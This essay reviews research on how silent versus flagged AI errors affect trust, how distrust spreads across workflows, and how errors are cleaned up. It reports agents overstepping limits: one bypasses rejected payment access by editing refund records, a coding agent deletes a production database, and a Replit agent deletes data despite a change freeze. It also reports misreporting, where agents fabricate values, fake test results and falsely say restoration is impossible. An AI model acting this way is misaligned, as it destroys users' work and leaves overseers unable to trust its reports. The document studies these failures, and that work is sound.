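Visible and silent errors can justify different amounts of distrust even when the system makes the same number of mistakes. Suppose the AI system gets 20 of 400 tickets wrong but attaches a warning to 18 of those 20. Of the 382 tickets without a warning, two are wrong, or about one in 190. The manager can concentrate on the 18 with warnings and mostly skip checking the rest.

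Now suppose the system makes the same 20 mistakes but never attaches a warning. One in 20 of the tickets without a warning is then wrong. Right and wrong tickets look the same, so the lack of a warning is no longer evidence that a ticket is right.

A manager who believed there were 18 warnings and then learns there are none should consider each unmarked ticket nearly ten times as likely to be wrong. The error rate hasn't changed, but the manager can no longer tell safe tickets from risky ones. One silent error doesn't prove that the warnings never work, since two slip through even in the better system. But it should shift the manager's view a good deal, because a randomly chosen unmarked ticket is that much more likely to be wrong in the worse system. An error that arrives with a warning shows that the warnings sometimes work, so in that respect it has the opposite effect.

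Silent errors also make older evidence less credible. The monthly report counted the bakery's ticket as a quick success, and once the manager knows that, every quick success in earlier reports is a little less convincing. A crash doesn't cast doubt on last month's figures. Confident wrong answers mislead people in a similar way to silent errors, and a few of them were enough to damage trust in an experiment where people bet on an AI system's answers.

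### Finding out late

Silent errors usually have longer to do harm. If somebody had caught the bakery's wrong status on Tuesday, they would have had to correct only one field, but by Friday there was also an invoice to correct.

In another of the survey's scenarios, an agent issues customer refunds through a payment system until the company changes its access keys. The payment system then rejects the agent's requests, so the agent edits the refund records directly. The records show the refunds as paid, but no payments go out, and nobody notices until a routine audit. If the agent had stopped at the first rejection and reported it, the company would have had one refund to sort out instead of most of a batch.

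In the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues studied, the more autonomous agents sometimes harmed people who had never used them. Those people didn't choose the risk and couldn't check the agent's work. The bakery's owner is one of them, and may lose trust in the accounting software company without ever learning that an AI system was involved.

Late discovery is separate from silence, since a clearly marked error that nobody fixes for four days also leads to an invoice. If people lose more trust after silent errors, some of that loss may be a reaction to greater damage. Damage isn't always necessary, though. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) found in *Assistant or Actor?* that users often regretted delegating when an agent had overstepped its authority, even if they rated the result a success.

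### A mistake or a lie?

When the manager finds the bakery's ticket, they could explain the error in two ways. The system may be bad at reading ambiguous messages, which is a failure of competence, or it may have marked the ticket as resolved to make its results look better, which would be closer to dishonesty. Research on how people judge each other suggests that the manager's trust will depend heavily on which explanation they choose.

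Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, showed 200 students a filmed interview with an applicant for a job as a tax accountant. The recruiter says that the applicant reportedly filed an incorrect tax return for a client in her last job, either because she didn't know the tax rules well enough or on purpose. She either apologises or denies it. An apology generally restored more trust when the accusation was incompetence, and a denial restored more when it was dishonesty.

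The researchers' explanation is that people know competent people have bad days, so they treat one failure as weak evidence of incompetence. But most people assume that an honest person wouldn't cheat even with the opportunity, so they tend to treat one dishonest act as proof of dishonesty. Later honest behaviour doesn't help much, because dishonest people also behave honestly when it suits them.

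The initial loss of trust need not be larger, however. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Silence Speaks Volumes*, used a similar interview and measured trust just before and after the accusation. Ratings of the applicant's integrity fell from 4.93 to 2.93 when she was accused of dishonesty, and ratings of her competence fell from 5.21 to 3.35 when she was accused of incompetence. The larger difference came after she responded. In the main experiment, willingness to hire her averaged 4.47 after an apology for incompetence but 3.06 after an apology for dishonesty, though each group had only 17 people. For both accusations, refusing to confirm or deny did no better than the less effective of apology and denial.

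An agent that reports success on a task it got wrong is a bit like an applicant who denies the accusation and turns out to be guilty. Kim and colleagues tested that case in a second experiment, in which 444 students also read an official ruling on whether the applicant was guilty. A guilty verdict did more damage after a denial than after an apology. But when the offence was deliberate, the false denial made hardly any difference on most measures.

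It is less clear that people see a silent AI error as dishonest. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants read about a chatbot that made up increasingly fantastical holiday suggestions. Most of their criticism was about factual errors, and far fewer people wrote about lying or deception. People can tell deception from error when they have evidence of bad intent. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people warned that an AI agent was manipulating them rated it much less ethical and less well-meaning, by about 0.85 standard deviations each, but didn't necessarily consider it less competent. People also seem to react when a robot's behavior is labeled as a matter of integrity. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from its instructions and then explained why. Trust recovered most when the robot blamed outside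 circumstances and least when it blamed its own integrity.

Calling the agent dishonest would often be unfair. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that when a tool failed, agents made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10–25% of cases. This depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response clearly indicated the failure. Agents that received a clear error message reported it honestly. *MCAIR* (2026) covers agents that wrongly report a task as complete, and defines the problem as a mismatch between the agent's report and its actions, without assuming an intention to deceive. A manager who sees only the false report can't tell a deceptive agent from one that never received an error message.

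### Missed errors and false alarms

Studies of alarms are another way to compare silent and visible errors. A missed fault is a silent error, while a false alarm is a visible one because the operator checks and finds nothing wrong. If silence were the main thing that destroys trust, misses should reduce trust more than false alarms do.

In some experiments, visible errors cost more trust than silent ones. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave 32 students a tracking task while an automated aid monitored a system for faults. The students did worse with an aid prone to false alarms than with one prone to misses. False alarms made them less inclined to respond when the aid sounded and less inclined to depend on it when it was quiet. Misses seemed to affect only their dependence on it when it was quiet. This fits Parasuraman and Riley's point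 that false alarms are a common reason for people to stop using automation.

*Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) reports the opposite result for software that detects meeting requests in email. People preferred a version that flagged too many sentences to one that missed requests, though both were right only half the time. Users can quickly ignore a wrongly highlighted sentence, but a missed request is harder to notice and takes more work to fix.

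People in Mittal and colleagues' survey likewise rated needless requests for permission as far less serious than most other failures. At the support desk, an unnecessary question takes the manager a few seconds, while a missed error can cost the bakery an hour's support fee. But false alarms add up. If the system asked about 200 of the 400 tickets each week, the manager would be reading half of them again.

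The comparison with alarms is limited because an alarm reports faults that arise elsewhere, whereas the AI system at the support desk both causes the fault and fails to report it. Zhu and colleagues give errors of commission, where a system does something wrong rather than failing to act, as an example of the errors with serious consequences that designers should try hardest to avoid.

### The missing experiment

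A direct test would have an AI system make the same wrong change, with the same consequences, for two groups of people. The system would warn one group about the error, and the other group would find it without a warning. The researchers would then measure how much each group trusted the system and how often they checked its work. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind.

Several robot studies come close to answering this question. In *Believing in BERT* (2016), a robot that made an error and apologised got better ratings than a less communicative one, and about the same trust ratings as a more reliable robot. A survey in *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (Shill, Hakim and Dey, 2024) found that trust rose when robots acknowledged their errors and fell when they failed repeatedly. In *Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots* (2022),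 227 people watched videos of a robot that either behaved normally or seemed faulty. The faulty robot lost almost no trust if it could speak.

These results favour systems that communicate, but the people in the studies could generally see the fault or knew about it, so the studies compare visible errors with and without an apology or some talk. Explanations can also make people trust a system too much. *Perfection Not Required?* (2021) cites research by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people who saw an automated system make errors grew more distrustful unless they learned why it might err. Learning this made them trust the system more, even when it didn't deserve it.

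The closest evidence on timing suggests that late discovery damages trust no more than early discovery. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, one group received warnings about the agent's manipulation during the study, and the other learned of the agent's true incentive only at the end. Once both groups knew, the people who had received early warnings still rated the agent's advice lower, by a third to a half of a standard deviation. But participants were judging manipulation rather than an honest mistake. The warnings also came from a separate tool, and an agent that reports its own error may get some credit for doing so.

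## Does distrust spread from one faulty step to the whole workflow?

Distrust often spreads from one faulty step to the whole workflow, though not always, and sometimes it should. The support manager who finds the bakery's wrong status could lower their trust only in the AI system's statuses. Psychologists call this *component-specific trust*, in which a person judges each part of a system by its own record. The manager could also start to doubt the invoices, the call list and the password resets. This is *system-wide trust* if the doubt spreads because the manager judges all the parts as one unit, so that one part's failure lowers trust in the rest.

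Much of the research on whether distrust spreads comes from aviation, where one person may have to watch many instruments at once. Studies of AI systems are newer and mostly address the slightly different question of whether one system's failure damages the reputation of others.

### Experiments with several gauges

In an experiment by Keller and Rice (2009), *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids*, participants flew a simulated drone while watching two gauges for faults. Each gauge had an automated aid that gave its own verdict, which participants could accept or ignore. Depending on the condition, an aid was right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time. Participants trusted a perfect aid less when it sat next to an unreliable one, according to the summary by Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*

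With only two gauges, the unreliable aid was half the system, which may be why participants distrusted the whole. Rice and Geels (2010) therefore used four gauges, three of them with perfect aids. They also removed the flying task, so participants only had to watch the gauges, and they made the unreliable aid miss faults instead of raising false alarms. The results were similar. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013) used eight gauges, one with an aid that was right 70% of the time, and distrust still spread to the aids on the other seven.

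In the eight-gauge experiment, visible errors again did more damage, as false alarms reduced trust in the working aids more than misses did.

Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) review research on system-wide trust in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*. They conclude that people who trust in this way can respond more slowly, perform worse and spend more time verifying, even with the parts that work. They also describe attempts to prevent system-wide trust. When Walliser, de Visser and Shaw told participants how well each component was doing, participants no longer trusted all the components equally, but one bad component still lowered their trust in the good ones. Kluck and colleagues gave four drones different colours, sizes and wing shapes, but distrust spread among them just as it did among four that looked alike.

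### From the oxygen masks to the chief executive

Distrust of one faulty device may spread to people as well as to other devices. Mehta and Rice, in *System Wide Trust*, asked 392 people in the United States and India to imagine a commercial flight on which the automation for the oxygen masks had failed. Participants rated their trust in that device and four unrelated ones, then in the pilot, the co-pilot, the flight attendants, the maintenance manager and the airline's chief executive. In both countries, the failure lowered trust in the other devices and in the staff. Emotion accounted for at least part of the effect.

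Rice and colleagues estimated how much a failure affects trust in two similar studies. In one, 94 Americans imagined a four-hour flight, and some of them imagined the oxygen masks dropping by mistake. In the other, 120 people imagined driving a rental car, and some of them imagined the low-fuel light coming on with the tank almost full. Everyone then rated five devices from -3 (extreme distrust) to +3 (extreme trust). The partial eta squared for the failure was 0.37 on the plane and 0.33 in the car. This is the share of the variation in ratings that the failure explains, after setting aside the variation explained by other factors.

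Those effects are large, but they cover all five devices, including the one that failed, so they overstate how much distrust spread to the autopilot or the brakes. The loss of trust also varied considerably between devices.

Rice and colleagues then tested which personal traits predicted how far distrust spread. Age, gender, income, education and familiarity with automation did not. The only predictor was how negatively people said they felt when automated devices fail, which explained 21% of the variation in lost trust for the devices that still worked on the plane and 18% in the car. Together with Mehta and Rice's finding about emotion, this suggests that some of the spread comes from a bad mood rather than from reasoning. But participants answered the question about their feelings after reading the scenario, so those upset by it may have given more negative answers.

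These passengers and drivers also had little information to judge by, since they knew that one device had failed but nothing about the other four. A support manager who has worked with the billing software for three years can judge it from experience.

### Do people generalise more from an AI failure than from a human one?

Longoni, Cian and Kyung, in *Algorithmic Transference*, report 13 studies of errors in government services, with 3,724 participants. In a typical study, participants read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had calculated the hours, and half read that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky would be to get calculations wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

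That gap was about a third of a standard deviation, both in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology. In other studies it was larger, up to a full standard deviation for a police system meant to prevent child abuse. Participants who read about an algorithm's failure were also less willing, by a quarter to half a standard deviation, to apply for benefits from an agency that used an algorithm.

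Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see algorithms as much alike. On average, participants rated the similarity of the algorithms doing such work at 5.60 out of 7, and the similarity of the people doing it at 4.46. In one study, the researchers told some participants that the states' algorithms had been trained by different contractors and had very little in common. The gap between algorithm and person then nearly disappeared (4.64 against 4.45). It also disappeared when the second state's algorithm made only an initial calculation and a person made the final decision. Participants' knowledge of AI, measured with a 16-question test, made no difference.

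The main weakness is that every participant read about a failure. Some of the gap may have existed beforehand, because people expect more mistakes from a state's algorithm than from its staff. In several studies, the researchers tried to address this by telling all participants that 35–40% of such calculations are wrong, and the result with the contractors is also evidence against a general dislike of algorithms. But a comparison group that read about no failure would have shown how much of the gap already existed.

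*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) did include such a group, but measured moral judgements, not trust. Participants read about a human or AI office assistant who either deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, or installed ordinary software and did the job. They rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others like it were to behave immorally.

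In the first study, with 720 people, the sabotage raised the rating for chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93 and for human assistants in general from 2.67 to 3.49. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. In the second study, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated all AIs and all humans. The rating for AIs rose from 2.51 to 3.61, while the rating for humans barely changed, from 4.05 to 4.15.

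Participants generalised from one personal assistant to personal assistants as a group, but not from one human to humans in general. The "double standard" in the title refers to how much opinions changed. Even after reading about the sabotage, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to behave immorally than humans in general.

Both sets of studies used written stories, but Richardson and colleagues had people work with several algorithms on forecasting and sorting tasks. When one algorithm performed badly, people became less willing to use unrelated ones, which the researchers call a "one bad apple" effect. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), who describe that work in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, add that the effect seems to work through people's confidence in what humans and AI can achieve together.

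### One assistant with several jobs

An AI system at a support desk may sort tickets, draft replies and issue refunds, all under one name. Biswas and colleagues tested whether people's opinion of an assistant on one task carries over to the next. Their 240 participants used one simulated assistant to find grammatical errors, plan a day trip and answer questions about pictures, in varying order. The researchers set its accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated the chance that the assistant would get the next one right.

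For every 10 points higher someone's estimate of how often the assistant was right at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was about 3 points higher, or 4 in a simpler analysis. If one person finished the grammar task believing the assistant was right 30% of the time and another believed it was right 60% of the time, the first would start the trip-planning task with an estimate about 9 to 13 points lower than the second, before seeing the assistant plan anything.

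Some of this may not be carry-over. People who trust automation in general began each task with higher estimates, by about 8 points for each extra point on a five-point trust scale. If they also finish each task with higher estimates, final estimates on one task will correlate with starting estimates on the next even if no distrust has spread. The main analysis allows for lasting differences between people, but the additional check covered AI literacy and enjoyment of demanding thought, not general trust. When the analysis left out participants' own estimates, the assistant's actual accuracy on one task predicted their starting estimates on the next. This is better evidence that some carry-over was real, because participants had no control over that accuracy.

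Biswas and colleagues seem too strict in treating any carry-over as irrational. They reason that the tasks are unrelated, so a rational person would start afresh. But the same assistant did all three tasks, and for all the participants knew, one that failed at grammar was poor overall. The grammar results were therefore at least weak evidence about travel planning. Whether 3 points in 10 is too much depends on how closely an assistant's abilities usually go together, which the experiment wasn't designed to measure.

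Participants also changed their minds slowly within a task. The researchers had asked each of them in advance how far one right or one wrong answer would shift their estimate. They used these responses to calculate how far the estimate should move each round under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. The actual estimates moved about half as far. People delegated more when they believed the assistant was accurate, so a wrong belief affected what they did. A manager whose low opinion of the system's work on ticket statuses carries over to refunds may keep doing refunds by hand for some time after the system has shown that it does them well.

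### When distrust stays where the fault is

In some of the earliest experiments, distrust did not spread. In the 1990s, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, each of which they could operate by hand or leave on automatic. Only one subsystem ever failed. According to Lopez and colleagues, trust in that subsystem changed without affecting trust in the others.

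In the master's thesis *The effectiveness of system-wide trust repair strategies* (University of Alabama in Huntsville), Atchley (2023) reached a similar result with three automated tasks that looked different and did different things. When the automation for a task involving animals became less reliable, participants lost trust in that task only. The thesis is weak evidence, however, because programming errors in another task, which involved dials, compromised the findings.

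In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science students had a real agent, OpenClaw, do five everyday jobs, always in the order shown here. They rated each job on scales from 1 to 5.

| Job | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
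| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students named this as the risky part. Their trust was much lower for that job but returned to its earlier level for the next one. There is no sign of lasting damage, since distrust of the agent as a whole should have kept the later ratings low. Every student went through the email job, though, so there is no comparison group, and the later ratings might have been even higher without it.

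The researchers call it *delegation regret* when a user is satisfied with the work but wishes the agent had asked first. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved their schedule as a file, even though the schedule was useful. The submission check had the highest stakes but didn't provoke the same reaction. In that task, the agent only gave an answer, which the student could verify before handing anything in.

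This suggests that distrust can stay confined to one faulty step, with two reservations. The email also had the lowest score for success, so some of the lost trust may have been about its quality. More importantly, the students objected to something they had watched the agent do. If they had instead discovered that a record they relied on was false, they would have had more reason to wonder about the other four jobs. Even so, 18 of the 20 students considered the agent riskier than an ordinary chatbot.

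### What might explain the difference

Distrust probably spreads more easily between parts that do similar tasks. The aids in the gauge experiments all did the same job on the same screen, while OpenClaw's five jobs had little in common. What the parts do may matter more than how they look, since Kluck and colleagues' drones looked different but did the same work, and trust in them still fell together. But similarity can't be the whole explanation, because the drivers in Rice and colleagues' study lost trust in both the fuel light and the brakes, which aren't similar.

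Those drivers had never used the brakes in question, and I expect direct experience to matter a great deal. For example, suppose that hearing about wrong statuses lowers the manager's estimate for another of the AI system's jobs from 99% correct to 95%, and that either estimate carries as much weight as 20 checked tickets. If the manager then checks 100 tickets for that job and finds no errors, the estimate should rise from 95% to about 99.2%, compared with about 99.8% if it had started at 99%. The gap shrinks from four points to less than one. This will take longer if the manager, like Biswas and colleagues' participants, changes their mind only half as fast as they should.

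The experiments roughly fit this prediction. Lopez and colleagues point out that only three studies of multi-part systems ran over several days, and that these are among the few in which people judged each part separately. Most others gave participants less than an hour with the system. Many also imposed time limits or a second task, and it is hard to judge eight gauges separately while flying a drone. A clerk with 90 invoices to send by five o'clock might also settle for one opinion of the whole system.

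Names and visible boundaries are what a company can most easily change. Lopez and colleagues tested them with 82 students and a simulated smart home in which voice assistants controlled the lights in four rooms. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had an assistant with a different name and voice for each room. At first every room worked perfectly. Then the living-room lights began to go wrong 40% of the time, and the assistant reported each error.

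With four voices, trust in the living room fell from 45 to 24 out of 100, and trust in the other rooms stayed about the same. With one voice, trust in the living room fell from 47 to 21, but trust in the other three rooms rose from about 46 to about 65. Lopez and colleagues count the one-voice result as system-wide trust, because a fault in one room changed opinions of the rest. But if distrust had spread, trust in the other rooms would have fallen. Those rooms may have looked good by comparison, or students who had rated a perfect system at 46 may simply have been correcting a rating that was too low. The number of voices made no difference to how often students used the automation.

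The case for giving each function its own name rests on a single experiment, in which the shared name did no visible harm. The evidence from Longoni and colleagues is a little stronger, since one sentence about different contractors was enough to stop people generalising more from algorithms than from humans. Any such statement has to be true, though. A company that gives one language model four names encourages its staff to distrust only the name that made the error, when they should distrust all four. Distrust should also spread in an example from Lopez and colleagues, a processing plant that is safe only if every subsystem works. Operators there should stop using all the subsystems as soon as one becomes unreliable.

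Finally, the studies examined different things. *Assistant or Actor?* suggests that people may carry their opinion of an agent's ability from one task to the next, while whether they want to approve an action depends on the action itself. After the bakery's ticket, a manager could therefore think the AI system a bit less capable at everything but want to approve only the changes that lead to a bill.

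### When should distrust spread?

In the gauge experiments, no aid used another aid's results, so a fault in one could not cause an error in another. But in a workflow where billing depends on the ticket's status, a wrong status can cause a wrong invoice, so users can be justified in distrusting an invoice even when the billing software is flawless.

Suppose that 300 of the week's 400 tickets are marked resolved, four of them wrongly, and each of the 300 leads to an invoice. Four invoices are then wrong even though the billing software made no mistakes, so replacing it would not correct them. The manager has good reason to place less trust in this week's invoices, but not in the billing software. A survey that asks staff how much they "trust billing" would not distinguish trust in the invoices from trust in the software.

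Distrust can also be justified when two steps share a cause of error, even if neither uses the other's results. For example, the AI system might also sort tickets into categories, such as tax or passwords. The manager thinks there is a 10% chance that the latest update damaged how the system reads messages. If it did, 10% of statuses and 10% of categories will be wrong; otherwise, 1% of each will be. Before checking anything, the manager should expect 1.9% of the categories to be wrong.

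The manager then reads one ticket at random and finds a wrong status. A damaged system is ten times as likely to produce one, so the chance that the update did damage rises from 10% to about 53%. The manager hasn't checked any categories, but should now expect about 5.7% of them to be wrong, three times as many as before. If customers choose the category themselves from a menu, the wrong status isn't evidence of category errors, and the manager's estimate should stay the same.

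Whether people are right to treat AI systems as alike also depends on how much the systems have in common. Longoni and colleagues consider it unlikely that different agencies' algorithms resemble each other, because each agency builds its own or hires its own contractors. If so, an error by an algorithm in Arkansas is weak evidence about one in Kentucky. But if two companies' support desks run on the same language model with similar instructions, an error at one gives the other good reason to check its own system.

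A third justification is that an error can show that later steps fail to catch mistakes. The bakery's wrong status went through the call list, the billing department and the monthly report, and nobody caught it. A support worker who clicked "resolved" by mistake would have caused the same invoice. The manager has therefore learned that no step between the status and the bill checks either of them against what the customer wrote, and should trust the workflow less to catch any wrong status, whether the AI or a person enters it. By the same reasoning, Mehta and Rice's passengers had some excuse for rating the maintenance manager lower, since the manager's staff presumably look after the autopilot as well as the masks, but their lower rating of the co-pilot is harder to defend.

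For the bakery's ticket, the test gives these answers:

| Part of the support desk | Connection with the wrong status | Should trust in it fall? |
|---|---|---|
| The bakery's invoice, its absence from the call list, its place in the monthly report | Each used the wrong status | Yes, all three are wrong |
| Other statuses the AI system has set | Same system, same kind of judgement | Yes, at least until the manager knows the cause |
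| Categories the AI system has assigned | Same system, different judgement | Somewhat, depending on the cause |
| The hourly rate on the invoices | None, because it comes from a price list | No |
| Password resets by a separate script | None | No |

Filling in the middle column requires knowing where the error began, which is particularly hard when the error is silent. In the gauge experiments, each aid monitored its own gauge, so a missed fault could be traced to a particular aid. The bakery's owner sees only an invoice for help that didn't work, and will probably blame the billing department. When the owner complains, the manager doesn't yet know whether the fault lies with the status, the clerk or the billing software. It is reasonable to doubt all three until somebody traces the invoice back to the words "I'll try that tonight". If nobody can trace it, the manager has no good grounds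 for clearing the clerk or the billing software.

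## What happens to the surrounding work after the error is found?

Correcting the bakery's ticket takes a few seconds, but dealing with the consequences of the error takes much longer. In any office, staff clean up in roughly the same order. They find when the information became wrong, list everything that used it, correct each result, tell the people affected, and decide what else to recheck.

### From the wrong status to the last correction

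The status of the bakery's ticket became wrong on Tuesday, when the AI system marked it as resolved. The date narrows the search, since anything that used the status on Monday used a correct one. After Tuesday, the wrong status affected the call list, the invoice, the automatic closing on Saturday and the monthly report. If a manager used that report to argue that the desk could manage with one person fewer, the error affected that decision too.

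Each result needs a different correction. The clerk can issue a credit note for the amount of the invoice. Software engineers call this a *compensating action*, a new step that cancels the effect of an earlier one. *Planarian* (2026) describes software for running AI agents and reports that agents and their users currently have to manage such reversals themselves. The managers can reissue the report. It is too late to make Thursday's call, so a support worker has to ring now and probably apologise. The owner, the clerk and whoever read the report need to be told what happened. The support manager then has to decide how many of the other 399 tickets to read again.

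Correcting the ticket alone can achieve little. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, using 150 simulated cases in shopping, travel and customer support. In each case, an AI agent kept notes from one conversation to the next, and at least one note was wrong, for example because it was out of date or belonged to a different customer. The agent had already used the note to reach a wrong answer before the repair began. The researchers identified the faulty notes for every repair method, so the comparison covers the clean-up but not the search for the cause.

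One method traces every claim, plan and action that used a faulty note. It keeps those that other evidence also supports, and redoes the rest if the final answer depends on them.

| Repair | Right answer afterwards | Good notes kept | Repaired cases that failed again when repeated | Calls to the model per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every note the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 78.9% | 43.1% | 4.1 |
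| Delete all notes | 40.7% | 0% | 19.7% | 4.0 |
| Let a language model choose what to repair | 77.3% | 100% | 12.1% | 9.8 |
| Trace, then redo what the answer depends on | 85.3% | 100% | 26.6% | 5.7 |
| Trace, then redo every step | 84.0% | 100% | 7.1% | 24.0 |

Deleting notes worked poorly, probably because the agent had already copied their content into its other work. Tracing worked much better, but more than a quarter of those repairs failed when the agent received the same request again. Redoing every step cut the failure rate to 7% but took about four times as many model calls. The support manager has a similar choice between correcting only the bakery's invoice and rerunning the whole week's billing from corrected statuses. Rerunning takes longer but may catch errors that nobody traced.

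Checking for other evidence would save the manager some work. If a customer rang to say a fix had worked, their invoice can stand, whatever the AI system based the status on.

The method repairs only what the agent stores, so it couldn't recall a payment. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026), Devvret Rishi of the security company Rubrik warns that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's systems are harder to undo.

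### When nobody logged the change

Tracing worked in that experiment because the agent's software had recorded which notes each step used. Wang, Yu and colleagues point out that if a link is missing from such a record, some of the affected work may not be found. This could happen if the support desk had no ticket history and the AI system overwrote the old status.

The manager would know that the ticket's status is wrong now, but not when it went wrong. That is a nuisance for one ticket, but it matters far more if the cause is a software update that affected many. If a log shows that the first error occurred last Monday, there are 400 tickets to read, which takes about 13 hours at two minutes each. If there is no log and nobody has checked the tickets against the facts for ten weeks, there are 4,000 to read, which takes about 133 hours.

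The other stages take longer too. The manager has to ask each department what it did that week if there is no record of what read the status. Somebody has to work out from the emails whether the ticket had been open or pending if the old value wasn't recorded. If four of the week's 300 invoices are wrong and nobody knows which, the company can either write to all 300 customers, worrying 296 of them unnecessarily, or wait for complaints. And if nobody knows which message misled the system, staff can't search the other tickets for the same phrase.

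*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories and tasks running over long periods, argues that developers who don't record the consequences of an agent's actions can't build a way to reverse them "even in principle". That may be true of automatic reversal, but people can often reconstruct events from records that other companies happen to hold. This takes a lot of effort, as the customers of a small software company found in April 2026.

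### PocketOS and the missing bookings

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April, an AI coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. This erased the live database and the backups stored on the same volume. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds.

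On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, but the rental firms had no record of these customers because PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and the payment histories held by Stripe, a payment processor. Firms that had joined PocketOS in the past three months were also missing from the restored database, though Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected that mismatch to take weeks to fix.

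It may have taken less, because Railway restored the data. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that it did so within 30 minutes of its chief executive speaking to Crane. Railway had kept separate backups at another site. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the deletion had made backups look unavailable on screen. Railway has since changed how it handles deletions. Some of Saturday's emergency work may therefore have resulted from a wrong status, this time in Railway's own software. The recovery probably also created work, since the firms had spent a day entering bookings into the old copy.

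A deletion is easier to notice than a wrong ticket status. Anyone who looked for a booking could see that it was missing, and in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, a security executive remarks that the agent "did not fail silently". PocketOS also knew almost exactly when the damage happened, so it could skip the first stage of the clean-up. We can't learn from this incident how long a wrong record stays hidden, or how people react when they discover one.

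It does show how much of the repair can fall on others. The staff at the rental counters hadn't chosen the agent and probably didn't know about it, but they spent their Saturday on manual work because of it. The billing mismatch is also much like the bakery's invoice, because the charge looks normal in Stripe and nobody would notice the missing account without comparing the two systems.

### Replit and the false reports

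In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent more than a week building an app with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. According to SaaStr's account, the agent deleted a live database of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, although Lemkin had told it to stop making changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post reproduced by NDTV and called it "unacceptable".

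The silent errors came before Replit's AI agent deleted the production database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quotes posts in which Lemkin, the user, complained that the agent had spent a day covering up bugs with fake data, fake reports and false results from unit tests, which check whether small parts of a program work. He also said it had created a 4,000-record database of fictional people.

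These claims rest on Lemkin's word, whereas Replit has confirmed the deletion. The accounts also differ on Lemkin's eleven warnings in capital letters. SaaStr says they were about the freeze on changes, but The Register quotes his remark about them just after mentioning the fictional people, so it is unclear what Lemkin had forbidden.

After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that restoring the database was impossible. Lemkin tried anyway and it worked. A Replit spokesperson confirmed to IT Brew that the agent had given false information, and SaaStr says this nearly prevented the recovery. Masad said this happened because the agent didn't have access to the right internal documents.

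That false answer matters more to the clean-up than the deletion does. The quickest way to find out what an agent changed is to ask it, and Crane also did this at PocketOS. But an agent writes its explanation afterwards, so it isn't a record made at the time. Someone who has just found false test results has to check each answer against another source, which slows every stage. SaaStr's account doesn't mention any harm to the people and companies in the database, so the extra work seems to have fallen mostly on Lemkin and Replit.

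### What people do next

One response is to check everything by hand. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that one of the lessons Lemkin posted afterwards was "Accept your new role as QA engineer", meaning the person who tests software for faults. Large companies add checks too. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* reports that in March 2026 Amazon's leaders promised more oversight of AI-assisted code changes, after such changes had disrupted the company's online shop.

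People may also keep a second set of records. A billing clerk who no longer trusts the status column could start a private spreadsheet of which tickets are actually resolved. The documented cases involve backups, and some are precautions by people who had lost nothing themselves. One customer, replying to sungkhum's thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* on Railway's customer forum, described adding an extra safeguard on top of the standard backups after reading Crane's post.

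A company can also keep an official second copy of its records. The consultant CJ Combs told IT Brew about a cleaning company whose agent updates job records from forms that employees upload. Because the agent could overwrite a good record and affect what people are paid, Combs set up a holding area for new records, where an employee is notified of suspected mistakes and can undo them.

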